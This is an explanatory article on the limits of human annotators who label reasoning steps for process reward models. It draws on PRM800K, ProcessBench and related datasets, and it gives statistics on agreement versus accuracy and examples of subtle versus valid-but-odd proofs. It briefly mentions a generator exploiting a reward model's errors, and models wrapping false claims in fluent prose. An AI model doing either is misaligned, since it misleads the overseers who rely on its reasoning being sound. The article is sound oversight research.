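# When annotators cannot judge a stronger model's reasoning steps: the human ceiling in process supervision

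## What step-level labels are and why annotators may fail to give them

Process supervision is a method of training language models to reason. A model writes out its reasoning, and human annotators mark each step right or wrong. Developers then train a second model to predict those marks, which can check far more reasoning than people have time to read. The method depends on the annotators' marks being correct. Once the first model works on problems that annotators do not fully understand, they may miss subtle errors and reject valid steps that look strange to them, and the second model may learn both mistakes. Some researchers call this limit the "human ceiling".

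Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, because a known answer or a machine-checked proof can sometimes show whether the annotator or the model was right. Other fields seldom have such a check, so results from mathematics may not apply to them.

### Steps, labels and reward models

The generator is the model whose reasoning people judge. A step is one unit of its written reasoning, usually a line or a short paragraph, that receives its own label. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem in which the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator, which is 14. The generator calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, cross-multiplies to get 5x = 2(3x − 7), and expands this to 5x = 6x − 14. Each line is a step that an annotator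 can check in seconds.

Under outcome supervision, the training signal depends only on whether the generator reached 14. Suppose it had written 5x = 6x + 14, which is wrong, then made a second sign error and concluded that x = 14. Outcome supervision would give this solution full credit. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so an attentive annotator would mark the expansion as wrong.

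In an early comparison at DeepMind, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Two models had nearly the same rate of wrong answers, 23.5% for one trained on final answers alone and 22.3% for one trained to imitate human-written solutions. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% from the first model contained at least one faulty step, compared with 11.4% from the second, although the ranges around both figures were wide. Checking only final answers can therefore miss a good deal of bad reasoning, and someone has to read the steps to find it.

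People cannot read everything, which is why developers train a process reward model (PRM) on the labels they do collect. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the standard form. For a problem $x$ and the first $t$ steps of a solution, $s_{1:t}$, the PRM computes a raw score $f_\theta$ and squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

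$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$$

The number $r_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is correct. Training adjusts the PRM to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled steps:

$$L = -y_t \log r_t - (1 - y_t)\log(1 - r_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if the annotator called the step correct and 0 if not. When the label is 1, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30, so training pushes the prediction towards the label. The annotator's label is the only information about the step's correctness in the formula. If annotators call some kind of step correct 80% of the time, the average loss on such steps is lowest at a prediction of 0.8, regardless of how many of them are actually correct.

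To compare whole solutions, a developer needs one score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities and used the product as the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give about 0.82, and forty such steps give about 0.45, so the product is slightly biased against long solutions. Using the lowest step probability instead avoids that bias, but the choice made little difference in their tests. A developer can use these scores to pick the highest-scoring of many sampled solutions to a problem, a procedure called best-of-N, or as rewards in further training of the generator.

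The definition of a step also needs care. Splitting text at line breaks works tolerably for algebra, but Zheng and colleagues note that it suits code poorly, because a line of code may make sense only together with lines far away from it. Outside mathematics, researchers have to decide what counts as a step before they can assess how well annotators label one.

### How PRM800K collected its labels

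The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. They used human annotators because they saw no simple way to automate the labeling. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a benchmark considerably harder than GSM8K. A version of GPT-4 generated the solutions.

Annotators gave each step one of three labels. A positive label meant that the step was correct and reasonable, and a negative label meant that it was incorrect or unreasonable. The paper defines the neutral label in two slightly different ways. In the main text it marks ambiguity, for instance a step that is subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. In the appendix a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, but does not advance the solution. Anyone who reuses the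 data has to decide which definition the annotators followed. The headline result changed little with how neutral steps were counted. It was 78.2% when they counted as positive and 77.4% when they counted as negative.

Under the appendix definition, a step could earn a positive or neutral label only if a person could easily verify its computations, and every other step was negative. A correct step that needed half a page of working was therefore labelled negative. The instructions for the main phase of labelling set the limit at roughly thirty seconds of checking, with some allowance for an annotator who was rusty in the topic, and told annotators to mark a step as bad if they felt the need for paper and pencil. This standard was sensible for a project that wanted solutions people could follow, but it means that some false rejects (valid steps with a negative label) may come from annotators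 who followed the instructions, not from poor mathematics.

In the main phase, annotators stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step. Lightman and colleagues chose this partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple and partly to limit labelling costs. Because every labelled step follows only steps that passed, each prediction can be read as the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, and the product score can properly multiply these probabilities. Stopping early also means that the data contain little about reasoning after a mistake, including cases where the generator corrects its own error.

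Annotators saw the correct final answer to each problem but no reference solution (a known correct solution to compare against). Lightman and colleagues worried that a reference solution would bias annotators towards one route, but thought the answer could help them clear up their own misunderstandings. Uesato and colleagues had instead shown annotators the GSM8K solution next to the generated one. Withholding the solution protects unusual but valid approaches, but it leaves annotators more to work out alone.

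Annotators could often tell that there was a mistake to find by comparing a solution's final answer with the correct one. To get more information from each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that their current PRM scored highly but that reached a wrong answer. Only about 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the correct answer.

One of their published examples shows how much that knowledge helps. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball into hers, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator counted 30 possible outcomes, took five of them as favourable, one for each colour the two could exchange, and answered 1/6. But after Alice's move Bob holds two balls of the colour she gave him, and returning either one works,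 so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The PRM gave the faulty step a high score. A person reading quickly might well do the same, but a person who knows the answer should be 1/3 will go back and look for the error. A proof or an argument about policy has no final answer to prompt that second look.

Lightman and colleagues screened annotators before they could start work. The researchers marked the steps in a set of solutions that an annotator could reasonably call incorrect, and each candidate labelled 30 of these gold questions. Candidates passed if they agreed with the gold labels at least 75% of the time, so they could disagree with the researchers on up to a quarter of the test. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more gold problems into each of the ten rounds of labelling and removed annotators whose quality slipped too far. Because the researchers wrote the gold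 labels, the test could not detect mistakes that they and the annotators shared.

The full collection was larger than the training set, with 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Before training, Lightman and colleagues discarded the labels used for quality control and any from tasks that an annotator had been unable to complete. The second exclusion matters for the human ceiling because annotators could give up when they got stuck, so the remaining data is weighted towards solutions they felt able to judge. The difference between the two totals cannot be used to work out how often annotators gave up, because it also includes the quality-control labels.

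The PRM trained on these labels picked the solution it rated best out of 1,860 for each of 500 MATH problems held back from training, and its picks had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. It beat an outcome-supervised reward model and a simple majority vote at every number of samples tried. On 234 questions from recent Advanced Placement exams and American high-school mathematics competitions, it chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for the vote. Newer models have long since exceeded the MATH figure.

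The result shows that ordinary annotators with an answer key and a clear rule can produce labels good enough to train a useful reward model for school and competition mathematics. The score counts final answers, so it does not measure whether the labels were right. Lightman and colleagues also did not train the generator against the PRM, so the generator had no chance to exploit the PRM's errors. They said it was unknown how far their findings would hold outside mathematics.

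### The human-ceiling claim

The clearest statement of the human ceiling is in Appendix B.1 of the revised version of Zheng and colleagues' survey, first published in October 2025. They argue that "cognitive scalability" is a more basic limit on human step labels than cost, the usual complaint. As tasks move from elementary mathematics to Olympiad problems and long plans carried out by AI agents, they write, checking the intermediate steps becomes "exponentially harder" than producing the final answer. Datasets such as PRM800K rest on the assumption that annotators are always right. That assumption fails once the generator starts to reason better than people do, because average annotators struggle to tell a subtle error from a correct step of a new kind. Relying on human labels alone therefore risks a ceiling, where the reward model penalises valid reasoning that the annotator could not follow.

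This argument is plausible, but Zheng and colleagues report no experiment on annotators and no measurement to support the word "exponentially". The benchmark scores in the same appendix are for reward models and model judges (language models that assess reasoning), not people. Earlier in the survey, Zheng and colleagues describe human-curated step data as a source of "high-fidelity signals".

Many researchers still take that more favourable view. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes manual step labels as reliable but expensive, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them in almost the same terms. Both cite Lightman and colleagues in support. Researchers therefore use PRM800K both as the standard example of reliable labels and as the example of relying too much on annotators. Its screening test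 and MATH score don't settle the disagreement, because neither shows how accurate the labels were on the hardest steps.

Part of the difficulty is that the phrase "human ceiling" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that annotators label less accurately as the reasoning gets harder. A labelling programme can test this with gold questions of graded difficulty. The claim is plausible because annotators struggle even with easy material. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems and gave them the reference solutions. They still removed about 20% of the data because some annotators agreed poorly with others or because annotators had flagged a problem as ambiguous. For one of their best models, the share of correct-answer solutions judged to have faulty reasoning was 3.4% on average. It was zero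 if both raters had to see the error and 6.8% if one was enough. Agreement also appears to fall as problems get harder, but it is only indirect evidence of accuracy because two annotators can share a mistake and a lone dissenter can be right.

Another claim is that the mistakes are systematic, meaning that different annotators tend to misjudge the same kinds of step in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues appeal to this idea when they predict that reward models will penalise valid but complex reasoning. If annotators err at random, collecting several labels for each step and taking the majority can help. If most of them distrust an unfamiliar technique, more labels only make the wrong verdict look more certain. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) lists proneness to bias among the limitations of human annotations, alongside scarcity and cost, but this does not establish which steps people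 misjudge or how often. The thirty-second rule in PRM800K is firmer evidence of a consistent bias, though that bias came from the instructions and not from the annotators' limits. A proper test of the claim would have several annotators independently label steps already known to be correct or incorrect, then check whether their errors cluster.

A reward model can be more accurate than its labels, so a fall in annotators' accuracy does not necessarily limit the model to the same accuracy. A PRM learns from hundreds of thousands of labels, and if their errors are scattered, it may learn the general pattern without reproducing the errors. It also starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. In a small example of this, Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on outcome labels, which mark every step of a solution as incorrect if the final answer is wrong, even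 the sound ones. The model's predictions agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the outcome labels. This is probably because the model could not predict from a sound early step that the solution would later fail, so it learned something closer to whether the reasoning was sound so far. Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to their dataset, but one example is enough to rule out a general law that a reward model cannot be better than its labels.

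The claim is most likely to be true if annotators' errors are systematic. If annotators reliably reject a valid technique, a PRM that fits their labels well will reject it too, and a better fit makes the problem worse. The harm done by a given pattern of wrong labels has to be calculated separately. A strong human ceiling requires errors that are both frequent and systematic, and the appendix by Zheng and colleagues provides evidence of neither.

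### Too little time and too little knowledge

Zheng and colleagues name "cognitive load" and "domain expertise" together as reasons annotators fail, but these are different problems. An annotator may know all the mathematics in a two-hundred-line solution and still miss a dropped minus sign in line 140 because the pay or the deadline allows only ten minutes. Another annotator may face a single line that applies a theorem from a field she has never studied. Another hour would probably fix the first problem, but in the second case it would at best let her discover that she cannot judge the step.

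Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe both pressures in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. They write that human evaluation costs more as reasoning grows longer, and that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors when tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty. A manager can respond to the first pressure by paying for more hours or dividing long solutions among several people. Money helps with the second only as long as there is a suitable specialist to hire, and specialists have limits too. The human ceiling therefore depends on which people a programme employs. A contractor who passed the PRM800K screening and a professor of number theory would reach it at very different points.

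A programme can find out whether its annotators lack time or knowledge by having them relabel a sample of steps where their own labels were disputed or mistaken, with generous time and no new information. If the verdicts improve, the first round was rushed. If annotators stay unsure, or become confident but are still wrong, they lack knowledge. Researchers cannot use PRM800K to distinguish the two problems after the fact, because an annotator might have given up for either reason, and the training set leaves out both kinds of case.

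In mathematics, annotators' lack of knowledge is becoming the larger problem. By late 2026, the strongest generators produce research-level work, beyond what most people hired to label steps have studied. Yang and colleagues (August 2026) start from the premise that direct human supervision cannot keep pace with the scale and complexity of model output.

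## Measuring how far annotators can be trusted

A labelling programme can find its annotators' limits by testing them on steps whose correct labels it already knows. It sorts items by difficulty, mixes in gold questions and planted errors, and has at least two people label each item independently. It then measures accuracy separately for valid and invalid steps, and records how long each judgment took and how often annotators could not reach one. The main expert-labelled datasets follow parts of this procedure, but their papers mostly report how often annotators agreed, which is easier to measure than accuracy and easy to mistake for it.

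### Known answers at each level of difficulty

The steps have to be sorted by difficulty first, because an overall average can hide the annotators' ceiling. Suppose annotators judge 95% of easy steps correctly but only 65% of hard ones. If 90% of the test steps are easy, their overall accuracy is 92%, and nobody notices how much worse they do on the hard ones. Difficulty has to be judged by something other than the annotators' own results, such as theource of the problem (a school textbook, a national olympiad, a research paper) or the share of the generator's attempts that reach the right answer.

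A researcher can write the correct labels for easy gold questions. On hard ones, the researcher may be no more reliable than the annotators, so the label should come from a computer calculation, a formal proof (one written so that software can check every inference) or a specialist who has days to work on the question. Each level of difficulty also needs enough questions. If an annotator's true accuracy is 75%, chance alone can move the score by about 15 points either way on a 30-question test, but only about 6 points on a 200-question test.

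Planted errors are mistakes that the programme inserts at known places in solutions already known to be correct. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark built from scientific papers, applies the idea outside mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 inserted the errors, and the researchers then filtered them in several stages. One stage removed nearly all the implementation errors, so a good score on the finished test is little evidence that someone can catch errors of that type. Another objection, raised by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Hard2Verify*, is that injected errors may not resemble the ones generators make on their own. A programme can guard against this by adding some natural errors that specialists have confirmed.

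The test also needs valid steps that look strange. An annotator who rejects everything unfamiliar would do very well on planted errors alone.

### Repeated labels in ProcessBench

The clearest figures on how annotator agreement changes with problem difficulty come from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 3,400 model-written solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step or recorded that there was none. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two collections of harder competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

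The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an examination and a tutorial. They still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which affected their speed and the quality of their labels, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed. The table gives the percentage of retained solutions on which the first three agreed, and the percentage that needed all five.

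| Problem set | Erroneous, first three agreed | Erroneous, five needed | Correct, first three agreed | Correct, five needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

Agreement falls at every stage from GSM8K's grade-school problems to Omni-MATH, for both erroneous and correct solutions. On erroneous solutions, though, annotators had to agree on which step contained the first error as well as on whether there was one. These solutions averaged 5.3 steps in GSM8K and 8.6 in Omni-MATH, so annotators also had more places to disagree on the harder problems. Some of the decline may therefore come from length rather than difficulty.

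People also have trouble locating errors outside mathematics. *How2Everything* (2026) had annotators look for critical failures in how-to procedures and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.273 in an early round, before the researchers refined the task. In the final annotations it was still 0.307 when annotators had to agree on the location of the first failure, so the researchers settled for whether a procedure contained any failure.

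Agreement can also depend on what kind of judgment experts have to make. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts labelled the elements of AI systems' reasoning and the links between them. Their chance-adjusted agreement reached 0.976 for elements but ranged from 0.737 to 0.913 for links. To decide whether a step is valid, an annotator usually has to judge a link, namely whether the step follows from what came before.

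The high agreement on correct solutions in ProcessBench should be read with some caution, because annotators who miss an error all give the same answer, "no error". Three people may therefore agree that a solution is correct when they have all missed a mistake.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose three annotators give yes-or-no labels, each is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. They are unanimous when all three are right or all three are wrong, which happens with probability

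$$p^3 + (1-p)^3 = 1 - 3p(1-p)$$

Three independent annotators who are each right 90% of the time all agree on 73% of steps, and at 75% accuracy they all agree on only 44%. Unanimity falls much faster than accuracy, so a programme should not be alarmed when its annotators often differ. The rate of unanimity is also the same for an accuracy of $p$ as for $1-p$. Annotators who are right only 25% of the time would also be unanimous on 44% of steps, so a programme could not tell them from the 75% group by their agreement alone. An accuracy of 25% is implausible for most work, but it is possible on a kind of step that most people misjudge.

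Shared blind spots break the assumption of independence. If all three annotators learned the same false version of a theorem, they will agree on the wrong label whenever it comes up. If such steps make up a tenth of the sample and the annotators make no other mistakes, they will agree on every step but be right on only 90% of them.

Mixing easy and hard steps can make annotators seem more accurate than they are. If annotators are always right on half the steps and guess on the other half, their accuracy is 75%. But they are unanimous on 62.5% of steps, and putting that figure into the formula gives an accuracy of about 85%. Estimating accuracy separately at each level of difficulty removes much of this error.

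Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, inferred accuracy from agreement in this way. Over four weeks, 13 judges helped them build the corpus of 5,062 model-written proofs covering 1,010 problems. All had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They gave one verdict on each whole proof and did not label steps. Their instructions were to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points, so a proof with a small slip could still pass.

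Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. Assuming the judgments were independent, Dekoninck and colleagues solved $(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.904$ for the error rate $e$ and got about 5%. That is a good result for difficult work, but the judges shared some aids. They saw official solutions where these existed, and after the first several hundred proofs they also saw a summary of possible problems written by the model o4-mini. If the summary omitted a subtle flaw, both judges might overlook it.

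Dekoninck and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's own before and after introducing the summaries, and found no significant change in agreement. This suggests that the summaries did not bias the judges towards the model's verdicts, but it cannot show whether pairs of judges missed the same errors. The 5% is best read as the error rate if the judges shared no blind spots.

### Separate figures for valid and invalid steps

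A coordinator reviewed the disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus and found that most involved an error one judge had overlooked. Judges apparently accepted flawed proofs more often than they rejected sound ones, which a single error rate does not show. Judges labelled about 57% of the proofs incorrect. If every mistake was an overlooked error, each judge must have accepted about 9% of the flawed proofs to produce the observed disagreement.

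The gap can be much wider for step labels, because most steps are valid. Suppose 900 of 1,000 steps are valid and 100 are not. An annotator who approves everything without reading it is 90% accurate. A careful annotator who catches 80 of the invalid steps and wrongly rejects 45 valid ones is only slightly more accurate, at 93.5%. Separate error rates for invalid and valid steps show the difference more clearly. The careful annotator accepts 20% of the invalid steps, compared with 100% for the careless one, and rejects 5% of the valid steps. More than a third of the careful annotator's 125 negative labels are also wrong, which matters when training a model on them. Lightman and colleagues report that 74.1% of the labelled steps in the main phase of PRM800K were correct, so an annotator who approved everything would have matched about three-quarters of the labels.

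The same imbalance inflates agreement between annotators. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce, given how often each person uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people tagged records of AI agents at work using 17 error codes. They agreed on 86.8% of their decisions, but kappa was only 0.472. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement, probably because most codes did not apply to most records. Kappa is a better guide than the raw percentage, but it still measures agreement, so it also rises when both people make the same mistake.

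A programme that combines several verdicts also needs both rates for the combined label, because the combining rule can reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, used a language model to review each solution eight times and accepted it only if no review found a substantive error. Such a rule catches more errors than a single review but also rejects more sound solutions. If each review had a 2% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound solution, and the reviews were independent, eight reviews would reject about 15% of sound solutions. A panel of people using the same rule would have the same problem.

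### Time spent and steps nobody could judge

Hard2Verify, the dataset by Pandit and colleagues, shows how long careful labelling can take. It has 1,860 labelled steps in 200 solutions, which three leading models of 2025 wrote for 80 recent problems from olympiads and similar competitions. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. One person labelled each solution, which then went through three rounds of human review.

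Hard2Verify's first round of labelling took an average of 90 minutes per solution, or almost ten minutes per step. An annotator who failed under PRM800K's 30-second rule might have succeeded with the time and aids that Hard2Verify allowed.

Review took another 63 minutes per solution on average. This probably covers all three rounds together, because 200 solutions at 90 plus 63 minutes each come to 510 hours, and Pandit and colleagues report a total of over 500. Each round would then take about 21 minutes, which is enough to catch a slip or a departure from the instructions but seldom enough to work through an olympiad proof afresh. Reviewers who start from an earlier verdict may also be inclined to accept it. Pandit and colleagues call the rounds "independent agreement checks" in one place and reviews to resolve disagreements in another, and they give no agreement rate, so it is unclear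 how often reviewers changed a label.

The dataset also contains fewer separate judgments than steps. The annotators had to mark a step as incorrect if it depended on an earlier error, even when its own logic was sound. Of the 780 incorrect steps, at most 200 can be the first error in their solution, and many of the others are incorrect only because of an earlier step. Anyone calculating annotators' accuracy from such data should count first errors or whole solutions, because otherwise one good or bad judgment may count five or six times.

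Annotators also need a way to say that they cannot judge a step, or they will guess. In the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues let judges abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted, and let them mark a borderline verdict as uncertain. Judges marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. That figure excludes proofs that no judge was willing to grade, because every proof in the finished corpus has a verdict.

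Judges disagreed on 9.6% of the proofs that two of them graded. If those proofs were typical of the corpus, both judges were confident in most of these disagreements. A programme therefore cannot rely on its annotators to flag their own mistakes and should compare their stated confidence with their results on gold questions.

Accuracy reports should include "cannot judge" responses. Suppose annotators face 200 hard gold questions, mark 60 "cannot judge", and get 126 of the other 140 right. They are 90% accurate on the questions they answered, but they labelled only 63% of the full set correctly. A programme that publishes only the 90% figure leaves out the 60 questions its annotators could not judge, which are most of the evidence about its ceiling.

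### What discarded items conceal

Published datasets often omit this evidence because their creators want clean labels. Zheng and colleagues discarded a ProcessBench solution if no three of its five annotators gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of all solutions during annotation and gave no breakdown by difficulty. The agreement figures in the table cover only the solutions they kept. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of these, averaged over all four problem sets. If the discarded 30% count as failures to agree, the share falls to roughly 46% of all solutions.

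The decline with difficulty may also be steeper than the table suggests. If, for illustration, annotators had failed to agree on 15% of the erroneous GSM8K solutions and 45% of the erroneous Omni-MATH ones, counting those discarded solutions would make immediate agreement on erroneous solutions fall from 57% on GSM8K to 26% on Omni-MATH. The published figures fall from 66.7% to 47.8%. The discarded solutions would be the most useful ones for finding a human ceiling because, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, they may include especially hard problems that may have been beyond the annotators.

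However, a solution could be discarded even when most annotators could tell whether it was correct. Five people choosing between two labels will always produce at least three matching votes, so asking only "correct or incorrect" would never have led to a discard. The disputes arose because annotators also had to locate the error. If two blamed the third step, two blamed the fifth and one found no error, four of the five would still agree that the solution was flawed. Without the individual votes, nobody can distinguish such cases from solutions that the annotators could not judge at all.

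Zheng and colleagues also discarded the fewer than 1% of cases in which the annotators agreed that every step was correct but the final answer did not match the reference answer. Unless the reference answer was wrong or the comparison failed, several experts had missed the same error. Most of these cases came from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Removing them was reasonable for a benchmark, but they are more revealing than the other discards because they are direct evidence of shared mistakes on hard problems.

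They could also detect such mistakes only when the final answer was wrong. Among Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer, annotators found a faulty step in 51.8%, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K. Flawed reasoning behind a correct answer is therefore common on hard problems, and any error the annotators missed in those solutions would have gone undetected.

PRM800K excluded unfinished tasks, which left a similar gap. Discarding doubtful labels can make sense for training, but researchers who want to measure their annotators should keep every vote, including those from unfinished tasks. They can then ask specialists to settle a random sample of the disputed items at each level of difficulty.

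### Estimating errors that nobody found

Even when annotators agree and finish everything, they may all have missed some errors. Capture-recapture gives a rough estimate of how many. Ecologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected the same code.

Suppose two annotators independently check the same set of solutions. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second annotator found 6 of the first annotator's 12, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. If her 10 errors are half of the total, the total is about 20:

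$$N = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the two annotators found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 of the estimated 20 remain unseen. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 5 errors in common the total would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17, so a programme should pool many solutions of similar difficulty before it relies on the result. It should also confirm that each reported error is real. If 2 of the first annotator's 12 were valid steps that only he rejected, the estimate would drop to about 17.

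The method assumes that an error caught by one annotator is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. This is seldom true of reasoning steps, because both annotators tend to find dropped minus signs and miss subtle misuses of a theorem. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the annotators look more thorough than they are and makes the estimated total number of errors too low.

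In the extreme case, the solutions might contain ten further errors that neither annotator knew enough to recognise. The counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, giving an estimate of 20 when the true total was 30. Capture-recapture can estimate how many errors annotators missed through haste or inattention, but not how many were beyond their understanding. The programme can check for such errors by planting subtle ones. If annotators catch half of the natural errors according to capture-recapture but only a tenth of the subtle planted ones, the solutions probably contain more hidden errors than the estimate suggests.

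## Telling a subtle error from a valid step that looks wrong

A step that looks wrong to an annotator may contain an error. It may also be valid but leave out its justification, use a method she has never seen, or rely on mathematics she never learned. The labels "correct" and "incorrect" can't distinguish these cases.

### Five kinds of doubtful step

| What is wrong, or seems wrong | Example | Suitable label |
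|---|---|---|
| False claim | "n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n." (At n = 40 it equals 41².) | Invalid |
| Missing justification | "n³ − n is always divisible by 6", with no reason, where this is most of the problem | Unjustified |
| Different level of detail | Two lines showing that n² + n is even, where the annotator would have taken it as obvious | Valid |
| Different but valid route | Adding 1 to n by pairing the numbers, where the annotator expected induction | Valid |
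| Beyond the annotator's knowledge | "By the Gelfond–Schneider theorem, √2 to the power √2 is irrational." | Cannot judge |

The last row describes the annotator, while the other four describe the step. A number theorist would call the example valid at once. An annotator who has never heard of the theorem cannot tell which of the other rows the example belongs in, so she has no grounds for marking it "invalid".

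A step that lacks justification is hard to tell from one that is just written in less detail, because every proof leaves something out. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, offer a workable test. They count an omission as a matter of exposition if a reader can recover the missing derivation without changing the claim, and as an unresolved gap if a necessary step lacks enough support for anyone to verify it independently. A confirmed error requires something definite, such as a false statement or a reproducible counterexample. They also have a category for checking too shallow to support any verdict.

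Labels with no intermediate values create additional disagreements. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), model judges could give a proof only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. They passed 45 proofs that the human grader had failed, and the human had given 32 of those a 4 or 5. A judge that found a proof mostly right but incomplete had to round to 1 or 6, and 6 was a pass. Annotators who can only label a step correct or incorrect have to round in the same way.

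The definition of an error can also put valid steps and errors in the same category. Uesato and colleagues defined a "major mistake" as either incorrect information or a step that the generator would have to undo to reach the solution. A true statement that leads to a dead end could therefore get the same label as a false one. PRM800K's neutral label partly separated the two.

### A smooth proof that fails and an odd one that holds

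A well-known false proof shows that all horses are the same colour. It claims that in any group of $n$ horses, every horse has the same colour, and it proceeds by induction:

1. A group of one horse satisfies the claim.
2. Suppose the claim holds for every group of $n$ horses, and line up $n+1$ horses.
3. Without the last horse, the remaining $n$ share a colour. Without the first horse, the remaining $n$ also share a colour.
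4. The horses in the middle belong to both sets, so the two sets have the same colour, and all $n+1$ horses match.

Step 4 fails when $n = 1$. With two horses in the line, one set contains only the first horse and the other contains only the second. There are no horses in the middle, so nothing shows that the two are the same colour. The step looks valid because it works for every larger $n$. A hurried annotator sketches five horses, sees three in the middle, and marks the step correct.

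A reader who sees the absurd conclusion knows to look for an error, much as the PRM800K annotators did when they saw a wrong final answer. In *Geometrical Sophisms and Understanding of Mathematical Proofs*, Kondratieva (2009) describes showing undergraduates a "proof" that every triangle is isosceles. The proof starts from the point where the bisector of angle B meets the perpendicular bisector of side AC. It drops perpendiculars from that point to AB and BC, then uses two pairs of identical right triangles to show that AB equals BC. Kondratieva remarks that without the absurd conclusion no one would have suspected anything. The error is in the sketch. Unless AB and BC are equal, the point lies outside the triangle and one perpendicular lands on the extension of a side, so a length that the proof adds should be subtracted.

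The second proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let $x = \sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$. If $x$ is rational, it is already an example, because $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational. If $x$ is irrational, raise it to the power $\sqrt{2}$:

$$x^{\sqrt{2}} = \left(\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}\right)^{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}^{\,2} = 2$$

In that case $x$ and $\sqrt{2}$ are the example. One of the two cases must hold, so an example exists.

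The proof is valid although it leaves open which case holds, because it relies only on the fact that every real number is either rational or irrational. A hurried annotator tends to look for the value of $x$, find that the writer never worked it out, and conclude that the hard part is missing. The Gelfond–Schneider theorem shows that $x$ is irrational, but the proof is clever because it avoids that much deeper result.

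A sceptical annotator could confirm the conclusion with an explicit example. The number $\log_2 9$ is irrational, because if it equalled a fraction $p/q$, the even number $2^p$ would equal the odd number $9^q$. Raising $\sqrt{2}$ to the power $\log_2 9$ gives exactly 3. This ought to make her less suspicious, but she would still have to check the original argument, because an argument with a bad step can still reach a true conclusion.

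A few mathematicians, the constructivists, would reject the proof on principle because they do not accept "either this holds or it doesn't" as a general rule of inference and want an explicit example. A labelling guide should state which standard applies. Otherwise, two careful annotators can give opposite labels that are each correct under the standard they used.

Experts also tend to judge by appearances. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), mathematicians often accept plausible arguments with little checking and are very sceptical of surprising ones, even when a line-by-line reading would confirm them. The paper describes a "smell" that experienced readers notice before they check any individual step. Relying on it has worked reasonably well for human proofs, because people with poor mathematical intuition usually make visible mistakes. Language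 models can write fluent textbook prose around a false claim, so the smell is probably a weaker guide to their work.

### How often models take another route

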